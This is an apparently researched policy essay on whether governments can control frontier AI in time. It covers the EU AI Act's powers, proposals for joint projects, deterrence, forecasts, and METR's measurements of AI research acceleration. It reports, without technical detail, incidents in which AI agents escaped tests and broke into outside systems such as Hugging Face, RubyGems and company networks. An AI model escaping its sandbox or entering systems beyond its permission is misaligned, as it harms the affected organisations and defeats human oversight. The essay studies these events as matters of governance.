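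Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, with the Soviet Union keeping its veto. Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to let in inspectors and give up its own bomb program while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

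On December 30 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, which never came, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American conduct during the talks probably didn't help. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and from that August the Atomic Energy Act kept it from sharing the technology, even with close allies. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, but had no say in its decisions and no access to the bomb after the war.

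The failure of the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on joint control of the atomic bomb suggests that such agreements are much harder to reach once one state is ahead. The leader has the most to give up, and the others suspect that any terms it offers will preserve its lead. The Soviet Union could also refuse because it expected to build its own bomb. A country that fell behind in an intelligence explosion might never catch up, so it would have more reason to accept a poor deal, but the leader would have less reason to offer one. Agreement would be easiest before any state had a clear lead, but fewer officials would see a need for it then. However, this was a single negotiation, and the two governments distrusted each other for many reasons besides the bomb.

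### Common rules in the European Union

The European Union has gone further than any other group of states in making common rules for AI companies. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, applies in all 27 member countries. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules for general-purpose models and has been able to investigate and punish their developers since August 2, 2026.

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) lets officials evaluate a model if its developer has not given them enough information, or if they suspect a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. They can demand access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) specifies that they may ask for the model's weights (its trained parameters), the computers that host it, and every kind of access that the developer gives its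 own employees. They can also make the company switch off any logs that would reveal what they are testing. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so it does not entitle the EU to keep a copy of the model and use it.

If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows it to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. In an emergency, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings, if early evidence suggests that the company has broken the law. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

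On paper, these powers give the EU far more visibility than the US government gets from its voluntary tests, as well as authority over releases in a large market. Unlike the June order against Anthropic, they come with published procedures. For example, a company has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

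The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents were the first test of these powers. The two companies voluntarily gave the Commission's AI Office some documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, as relayed by Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on October 9 that the office's first requests covered three topics, including security and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

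In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins but had not publicly ordered them to change anything.

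Companies have also failed to report incidents. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted the report the act required about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test.

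It is unclear whether the act applies to a model that is still in testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of a simulated test and enters a real company's computers could count as either exempt testing or real-world testing. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply to advanced models from the start of their large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out that the act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale, and found no clear consensus on how the powers apply before then.

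The EU's power over an intelligence explosion depends partly on whether its AI Act covers models used only inside a company, which is unclear. A company that uses an unreleased model for its own work has arguably put it into service, which would make the act apply. But the act exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. A court could treat an AI that spends all its time improving other AIs as either a working product or a research tool.

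The European Commission knows about the issue. Its *AI scientific panel* page records a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control and recursive self-improvement. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the EU AI Act, thinks the AI Office has enough legal power but needs more money, expertise and political support.

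### Companies based outside Europe

The act applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, even one based elsewhere, according to SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*. American companies therefore have to obey it or give up their European customers. This puts strong pressure on companies that earn much of their income in Europe, but only while they want to sell there.

If an American company trained a model in Texas and used it only to develop the next one, the Commission could threaten the company's existing European business but could not send officials to the data center or stop the training. The company might decide that several months of faster progress were worth more than its European sales. The US government could also back the company. By contrast, Anthropic could not avoid the June order by leaving a market, because its offices, staff and most important computers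 were within reach of American law.

A ban on sales may also come too late to matter. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could respond to a restriction by shutting down the model and switching to another. He suggested that regulators clarify what precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes a safety problem. Such a requirement would reach further into development, though a company outside Europe could still refuse.

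Belfield proposes strengthening common rules through an International AI Agency, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. It would check that each member country had proper rules for frontier training, and countries without approved rules could not import advanced chips. National regulators might eventually have to approve a training run before it began, which would give states direct power over training. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the main nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

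The threat of an import ban would work best against countries that have few chips. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power and designs the leading chips, so other countries could not easily use a ban to make it accept rules it disliked. International rules would cover its companies only if the US government wanted them to.

### A jointly run project

Governments could also build frontier AI themselves. Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. The allies might include Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but Belfield considers the F-35 fighter jet a better model. The F-35 is an American-led weapons program in which allies get access and contracts according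 to what they pay, whereas CERN does research with little military use.

The partners would first agree on funding and order a new generation of chips in advance, because companies would already have bought the current generation. They would then train a trial model under strict security. If that went well, they would build larger computing clusters and later bring the remaining private and national projects into the partnership. Finally, they would use the project to negotiate limits with rivals such as China.

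Belfield's proposal compares an allied project with leaving frontier AI to companies or to one government, and ranks the three options on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, resistance to misuse, peacefulness and avoiding a hostile race. It comes second to a national project on security, because more people would have access to the secrets. It comes last on feasibility, where private companies come first. The rankings are Belfield's judgments, and the one on feasibility matters most for predicting what will happen.

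Decision rights are the hardest part. A project could give its members power in several ways.

| Decision rule | Who could approve a training run | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All members together | Any member could block the project |
| One vote per country | A majority of members | Small countries could outvote the United States |
| Votes partly based on funding | Members with enough combined votes, mostly large funders | The United States could still lose a vote |
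| Fixed, weighted votes | Members with enough combined votes | The weights could become badly out of date |
| American leadership with consultation | The US government | Allies could only object or leave |

Belfield expects an arrangement in which no joint decision would bind the United States, because it would probably not join a project in which it could be outvoted. The computers would be in the United States, and American agencies would be in charge of security. The project would therefore be under American control, with foreign partners. The history of the Manhattan Project gives the allies good reason to worry about what would happen to them once the AI project succeeded.

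Forethought favors fixed, weighted votes, which would give allies a real share of control. The votes are fixed because after AGI a country might be able to enlarge its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and outvote the others. They are weighted because, with one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

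Allies have some bargaining power. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines, and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. If Washington excluded them, allied countries could withhold those supplies or combine them in a project of their own. Belfield considers this a distant second choice for them, partly because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection. Allies could also ask for chips that do not start a frontier training run until every partner has approved it with a cryptographic signature. That would give each partner a veto it could enforce without a court, but engineers would still have to develop tamper-proof chips.

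A joint project would control its own models from the start, but it would control frontier AI as a whole only after absorbing its competitors. Belfield suggests doing this by selling the best chips mainly or only to the project. Until then, a company outside the project could start an intelligence explosion. The argument for sharing costs also depends on frontier training becoming too expensive for private investors, who have so far kept paying for it.

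### Restraint through threats

Rival states might limit each other's AI projects without a treaty or a common authority. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without expecting a devastating reply. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

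They argue that a state that built superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger every country, or keep control and dominate the others. Other powerful states would therefore want to stop the project. They could probably do so, because a frontier project depends on large data centers and many employees, which are hard to hide or protect from espionage, sabotage and, in the extreme case, military attack. A government that expected this response would have little reason to try for superintelligence alone.

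Hendrycks and colleagues consider this standoff the default, which states are already in and only have to recognize. To maintain it, they think governments should make clear which actions would provoke which responses, put large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. The standoff is meant to delay superintelligence while states work out safer terms for building it.

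One argument against an American Manhattan Project for AI is that a huge government facility would be easy to see from space, and China might attack or sabotage it before it succeeded. The paper argues that a voluntary pause probably wouldn't work either, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz doubts that the standoff already exists. Deterrence requires leaders to believe that superintelligence is possible, that their rivals believe it too, and that those rivals would risk a war to prevent it. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly judging that nobody would do enough to stop it. The moment when an AI project becomes intolerable is much harder to identify than a nuclear test, so leaders could keep telling themselves they did not have to act yet.

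The threat also has to be very convincing, because a state could gain so much from superintelligence. Suppose a state would gain *B* from a successful bid and lose *C* from a failed one, and thinks its rivals will stop it with probability *q*. The bid looks worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*B* is greater than *qC*, so deterrence works only if *q* is above *B*/(*B* + *C*). If the gain is nine times the loss, the state has to believe that its rivals are more than 90% likely to stop it. Increasing the loss from failure would make deterrence easier, but rivals could do that only by threatening a wider conflict.

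Mowshowitz also questions whether rivals could stop a project for long without starting such a conflict. Limited sabotage might delay it by a few months, and a strike on data centers could lead to full-scale war. Sabotage may also get harder as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors. A software feedback loop also poses a problem for the theory because it could begin on computers a company already owns and look like normal business from outside.

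Deterrence lets a state block a foreign system but not direct it. It could still lead to more state control at home. If China threatened to attack over an American company's training run, Washington would have a strong reason to take over the decision to proceed, because a private executive could otherwise provoke the attack. Pressure from rival states could then make Stein-Perlman's prediction come true. If deterrence kept everyone from building superintelligence, the prediction would remain untested.

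### The United States and China

The US and China began with a dialogue on frontier models, which came up as a possibility around the May summit in Beijing and became official after another summit in September. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reported that the US had announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American company's AI escaped and attacked Chinese computers, but it gives neither government any power over the other's models. It also depends on each government knowing about accidents at its own companies. The White House cannot warn Beijing about an accident that a company has not disclosed, and the June order and September accord both leave most disclosure to the companies.

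Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

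Even Bessent's version would limit only how armed forces use AI, not who trains a model or how powerful it becomes. The Chinese wording is broader, but a company could keep its AI under human control by leaving its chief executive in charge, without any government involvement. The agreement does show that both leaders consider AI important enough to discuss in person. It would matter more if officials published a text and appointed someone to check that both countries were following it.

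### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On November 30, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, warning that it might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) sets out a plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

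Few heads of government have described an intelligence explosion so directly, and the G20 includes the United States, China and the EU. But the compact is only a proposal, and the G20 cannot punish members that break their promises. The compact would give governments power over frontier systems only if they wrote its principles into their own laws. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Britain may therefore ask others to accept binding rules before it has any of its own. A British law would have practical effect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

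### Why groups are slow, and what could speed them up

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its powers over general-purpose models took effect more than five years later. The US government restricted Anthropic's newest models three days after their release. The US could act faster partly because it used an existing law, while the EU had to write a new one. Groups of states usually have to write new rules, because few existing treaties let them give orders to a company. Belfield expects the proposed international institutions to take years or decades to build.

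Much of the delay comes from members wanting different things. A country with leading AI companies fears losing its advantage, while a country without any may care more about getting access. Members also have unequal information, because the government closest to the companies usually learns about a new capability first. Each country also needs a way to check that the others are complying before it accepts limits that could leave it behind.

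Groups can act faster if they delegate power in advance. The European Commission can issue an emergency order against a model without a new vote of 27 governments, because the members have already given it that authority. Countries could do the same for frontier training by agreeing on what evidence would trigger a halt and who would order it. A small group, especially one made up of the few countries that supply advanced chips, could agree more quickly than the whole world.

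A serious accident might make governments more willing to compromise. So far the break-ins have led the EU to ask questions, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said she will bring the leading companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. But fear alone may not be enough. The Baruch Plan was ready within a year of Hiroshima but failed because neither side would go first. The United States and China could reduce that problem by taking small steps at the same time, such as each opening one large data center to inspectors before discussing limits on training. They would need to start while the gap between their best models was small enough for both to gain from a deal.

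## Forecasts and scenarios compared with events

Since 2024, several researchers have predicted when and how the US government will take charge of frontier AI, and forecasters have estimated how likely this is. Some of the predicted dates have passed, and most of the others fall before 2030. By December 2026, there was enough evidence to tell which parts of these forecasts were matching events.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

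In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the approach of superintelligence. One of them, *IV. The Project*, predicts that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project." A later passage gives a wider range, "by late 26/27/28".

Like Stein-Perlman, Aschenbrenner expected the state to step in once AI was visibly powerful. He compared AI to COVID-19, which many American officials dismissed in early March 2020. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. He thought the equivalent shock for AI might be a system that hacked critical infrastructure on its own or helped novices make biological weapons. The discovery of Chinese spies in American AI labs might add to the shock.

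Aschenbrenner thought the project could be a joint venture between the government, cloud companies and AI laboratories, perhaps like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, rather than literal nationalization. In his scenario, the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

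By December 2026 the shocks Aschenbrenner expected had come, first with Mythos and then with the break-in at Hugging Face, but the government project he predicted had not formed. The companies were still rivals with their own researchers, and Congress had not funded a merged effort. His prediction runs to the end of 2028, so *Situational Awareness, a two year scorecard* (2026) reasonably marked it "Open" in June.

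The scorecard marked Aschenbrenner wrong for predicting that freely downloadable models would fall far behind. It put the best of them three to six months behind the leaders. This weakens the case for a government project, because locking down American laboratories gains the United States less if rivals can get nearly equal models that soon. A commenter replied that the gap was still large enough to keep an arms race urgent.

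The words "some form of" make the forecast hard to refute. A supporter could describe a large Pentagon contract in 2028 as a government AGI project, even if companies still decided what to train. The predicted merger, congressional funding and secure site are much better tests.

Aschenbrenner also thought the government would inevitably step in, but he was unsure whether it would do so a couple of years before the intelligence explosion or in the middle of it. He expected the explosion to be underway by 2028 or 2029, which leaves little time for the government to act beforehand. He was therefore much less confident about the early warning that Stein-Perlman predicted than about state control.

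### The state's role in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, depicts the US government getting involved late. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American AI industry. The first half describes what governments do at each stage.

| Date in the scenario | What governments do | Record to December 2026 |
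|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalize AI research and pool its companies' computing power | China has announced no such project |
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon quietly hires OpenBrain for hacking, data analysis and research | The Pentagon signed with Anthropic in July 2025 and excluded it in 2026 |
| February 2027 | The president declines to nationalize OpenBrain, then sends security staff after China steals a model | Not yet due |
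| May 2027 | OpenBrain's researchers are given two months to get security clearances | Not yet due, though the June 2026 order kept foreign staff from two models |
| August 2027 | The White House makes plans to give OpenBrain other companies' data centers | Not yet due |

Of the predictions whose dates have passed, the one about China was the boldest, and it appears to have been wrong. Traders in Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* had given it a 13% chance. A secret program could still exist, but in the scenario China's best researchers merge into one group over the following year, which would be difficult to hide.

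The scenario also did not anticipate how the US government would first use coercion. In it, OpenBrain stays on good terms with the president, and officials worry mainly about theft. The government's first strong measures were actually against a company it was quarreling with, and the June order restricted models already on sale. The scenario was more accurate about the technology industry's influence. Its president holds back from nationalization after advisers warn that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Trump reportedly delayed his own, much milder order in May 2026 after calls from technology leaders.

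According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the government "wakes up in early 2027". By June, AI systems are doing most of OpenBrain's research, but the White House does not realize that an intelligence explosion is underway until August. Officials then consider using the Defense Production Act to raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

The scenario has two endings. In one, the US government combines the leading projects, and a committee of officials and company leaders ends up controlling a superintelligence. Stein-Perlman's prediction would then be partly true, because the state would share control and gain it only after the explosion began. In the other, officials and the company keep racing China and the AI kills everyone, so the prediction would not apply because nobody would be in control.

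In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed the group had predicted. A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. The scenario puts the White House's realization in August 2027, 28 months after its publication. At 70% to 90% of the predicted speed, it would come between November 2027 and August 2028.

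This calculation assumes that governments do not change the pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that studied the authors' models before publication, expected slower progress partly because of government intervention. A state that intervened early could delay the explosion, giving itself more time to take control.

A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent and reveal steps that people have overlooked, but it can't show that the chain is likely. If each of five steps has a 70% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of all five is about 17%. Adding vivid details can make a scenario more persuasive but less probable.

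### Crisis exercises

*AI 2027* drew partly on wargames, in which people play governments and companies during an imagined crisis. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, also runs exercises based on its scenarios, with participants from universities, technology companies and public policy, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*.

Role-playing exercises can reveal choices that a lone author would not think of. For example, one player may seize a company's data centers and force another to decide whether to obey. But the organizers choose what the AI can do, what officials know and how quickly events unfold. If they announce at the start that superintelligence is six months away, they remove the problem of getting officials to recognize it. Players also don't risk losing an election or a lawsuit.

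An exercise would be useful evidence about state control if many groups of experienced officials faced the same crisis and differed only in when they learned that AI was doing most of the research. Comparing how often groups told earlier and later took control of training before the explosion would show how much early knowledge mattered, at least among people who knew they were playing a game.

### Four pathways

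*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it soon.

| Pathway | Who decides on frontier training | Closest events by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Governments together, which can stop it everywhere | Calls for limits, but no agreement |
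| US National Project | The US government | Orders about access, but no project |
| Light-Touch | Companies | Companies still decide what to train |
| Threat of Sabotage | Each state, under threat from its rivals | No known sabotage of a frontier project |

Barnett and Scher rate each pathway by its dangers, not its likelihood. They consider the risk of losing control of AI low under a halt and high under both a national project and light-touch regulation. These ratings explain why they favor a halt. Barnett and Scher call the pathways illustrative and expect a mixture of them, so almost any outcome would fit their description.

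Their one prediction is that the light-touch approach is likely in the short term but will not last once private AI seriously affects national security. Nineteen months later, the US government was much more involved in releases, as they expected, but still left training to the companies. They gave no date for the change, so this cannot count as a failed prediction.

One of the pathways, a US national project, would aim both to keep powerful AI from adversaries and to build better AI for the government. The June 2026 order pursued the first aim by barring foreigners from two models. The government has done much less about the second, which would require it to direct training.

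Some combinations of pathways are unstable. A threat of sabotage works only if a project's security is good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt the work. A national project would try to shut those governments out, and if it succeeded, they might have to attack early or give up the threat.

### The Cairo Review's stages and triggers

In June 2026, soon after the restrictions on Anthropic's models began, The Cairo Review predicted that US control would grow in three stages. It would start with visibility, move to conditional permission for some training, releases and users, and end with operational integration with military and intelligence work.

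The government has not followed that order. It had blocked a release and chosen users, both parts of the second stage, while most federal reporting was still voluntary. Parts of the third stage had also begun. Anthropic had placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, which was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A government can evidently use frontier AI for secret work, and stop a company from selling it, without first requiring companies to disclose what they are training.

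The essay also named four triggers that could push Washington toward the third stage or beyond.

| Trigger | Closest event by December 2026 | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Signed a voluntary accord with six companies |
| Officials learn too late of a training run, advance or deployment | Companies disclosed break-ins by models still in testing | Asked for internal checks and outside audits |
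| The military comes to depend on frontier models | Agencies used Mythos, but the Pentagon excluded its maker | Defended the exclusion in court |
| China makes a breakthrough or a rival gains a military advantage | No comparable public shock | Began an AI dialogue with China |

The first trigger clearly occurred, at least for hacking. The second occurred only partly, because the models in the break-ins had not reached the point at which the June executive order invites government testing. Neither led to mandatory reporting or control over training. The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use fits the third trigger, but it came months before the forecast. The Pentagon also said it had many other suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with dependence on one.

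The weak response does not refute the essay, which says only that the triggers "could" have this effect. The essay makes a firmer claim about the confusion over who had authority to approve Fable 5, calling it "unlikely to survive future incidents." The attack on Hugging Face was a major incident, and nearly five months later no federal law specified who could approve or stop a release. Pressure for such a law did grow, as the essay predicted, and company leaders were among those asking for one. Some in Congress were considering more extreme measures even before the summer. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

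The essay also suggested that AI that can improve itself without people might arrive within a year, by about June 2027. It warned that no single event comparable to the first atomic test would mark its arrival. If so, people may still disagree about whether the prediction came true long after officials needed to act.

### Probabilities from forecasters

Forecasting platforms avoid some of this vagueness by writing rules for what counts. Metaculus collects probability estimates from users, while people trade with real money on Kalshi and play money on Manifold.

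Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers control of any such company or project before 2029. In autumn 2025, 82 forecasters put the chance at 20%, and by June 4, 2026, 111 forecasters put it at 23%. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic and the announcement of Mythos came between those dates, so forecasters apparently did not consider either a major step toward a takeover. The order against Fable 5 came eight days after the June 4 forecast.

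A similar Kalshi market pays out if the government takes "operational control" of a private AI company or project before 2030. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company* gave the price as 37% on March 18. In April the price fell nine percentage points and recovered two days later without any obvious cause. Octagon AI gave it as 40% in early June. By then people had traded only 419 contracts, each worth at most $1, so the price may reflect the views of very few people.

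Part of the gap between Metaculus and Kalshi comes from the extra year. If the chance of a takeover is the same each year, 23% by the end of 2028 implies about 30% by the end of 2029. The remaining ten points could reflect different wording, different forecasters or the thin trading.

Manifold's figures are much higher. Its question *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* separates hard nationalization, which involves majority federal ownership, from a softer kind. CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* shows the price of another Manifold question.

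| Question | Source and date | Probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalization of a listed company by 2030 | Manifold, September 2025 | 78% | 9 |
| Hard nationalization of a listed company by 2030 | Manifold, September 2025 | 47% | 9 |
| Nationalization of a top US laboratory by 2030 | CoinRithm, June 2026 | 65% | 39 |
| A US law requiring cybersecurity for AI models before 2030 | Metaculus, June 20, 2026 | 85% | 59 |
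| US restrictions on computing capacity before 2050 | Metaculus, June 4, 2026 | 39.9% | 106 |
| A US-China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Metaculus, June 4, 2026 | 9% | 144 |

The Metaculus figures deserve more weight than Manifold's because more people contributed to them. They suggest that forecasters consider security rules much more likely than a takeover. In autumn 2025, 82 people gave a 40% chance that the US government would require security clearances before 2028 for the staff who lead research on the top models at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic (Metaculus, *Will the US government mandate security clearance*, 2025). That was twice the chance they gave to government control.

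*USG Role in Advanced AI Development* reports a more detailed forecast of whether a project led by the US government will build and acquire an advanced AI milestone called AIR-10. Subject-matter experts put the chance at 40% on average, and forecasters at 28%. They were very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. They considered a government-led consortium the most likely form, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. A government laboratory and a nationalized company got 4% each, and legal compulsion of a company got 3%, so a nationalized company accounts for only about an eighth of the total. If these forecasters are right, people watching for a government purchase of OpenAI or Anthropic could miss the more likely ways for the state to take charge.

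Even a forecast question with careful criteria can be open to dispute. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* stood at 14%, with four traders. Its criteria include the power to override the company's leaders on the development or deployment of AI models. Two months later, the government overrode them on deployment for 18 days. A strict reader could say this met the criteria, while others would require lasting control of the whole company.

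Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that markets gave the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic a 28% chance of sticking. This forecast is also hard to score, because the government had used two laws, and by autumn one court had ruled against the government and another for it. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about the forecasters' skill, since events with a 28% chance should happen more than a quarter of the time.

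Markets on government ownership can also mislead because a stake doesn't necessarily bring control. The price of a contract on a federal stake in OpenAI rose from 14% to 64% within days in June 2026, according to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*, largely because of public statements. Under Kalshi's rules for such contracts, announcing a stake can be enough, and options to buy shares later are also covered. Traders could therefore win if the government announced a passive holding like its stake in Intel, which would give it no say over what OpenAI trains.

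None of these questions is about whether the state will gain control before an intelligence explosion. If an explosion began in 2027 and the government took over a company in 2028, the Metaculus question would resolve as yes, but Stein-Perlman would have been wrong about the timing. A better question would be whether a government can stop a leading company's next training run on the day AI systems first do most of that company's research. Forecasters would have to agree on how to recognize that day.

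## Whether governments can act in the time available

To control frontier AI before an intelligence explosion, a government has to see the need, choose a measure and put it into effect. Let *A* be the date on which officials appreciate that advanced AI could decide who holds power, *D* the time they take to decide what to do, *C* the time they take to carry out the decision, and *E* the date on which the explosion begins. Control comes in time if

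*A* + *D* + *C* < *E*.

Deciding and acting must together take less time than the window between appreciation and the explosion, which is *E* − *A*.

All four terms are uncertain. Officials change their minds on different days, so *A* is the date on which someone with enough authority changes theirs. *D* depends on who objects. Trump signed his first order on testing frontier models 12 days later than planned, reportedly after technology leaders called him. *C* depends mostly on whether the government already has the legal power it needs. The US Navy took over radio stations a day after Congress declared war because a 1912 law allowed it. The EU had to write a new law, and its powers over general-purpose models took effect more than five years after the Commission first proposed the AI Act.

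*E* is the hardest to assign a date to. AI systems take over research gradually, and a company has to train and test several models before anyone can tell a faster trend from one unusually good model. The best evidence that progress at Anthropic had sped up came out in November 2026 and concerned the previous year. Officials may therefore not learn when an explosion began until it is well underway.

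The dates also affect each other. A demonstration strong enough to convince a president will probably come from a very capable system, so *A* may arrive only when *E* is close. But a government that restricts chips or training would delay *E* and give itself more time.

### Measurements of AI research speed

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, tracks AI progress by time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

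The doubling time has been falling. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days.

Time horizons mostly measure work that a computer can check, such as programming. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is much closer to a senior AI researcher's work than fixing a program is, so a company could have models with very long time horizons and still need people to choose its experiments.

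METR made a more direct measurement inside Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

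The main published evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The LessWrong user dprkay found in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that the scores also fit one large jump with Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. A single jump would be less worrying than a steady acceleration because it need not happen again.

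METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. This suggests that an intelligence explosion had not begun by October, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

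Anthropic meets its own threshold for acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On November 10, the company told investors in a filing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published a document saying that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) points out that the two statements are compatible, because the document assessed only Mythos 5.2, whereas the filing also took account of future models.

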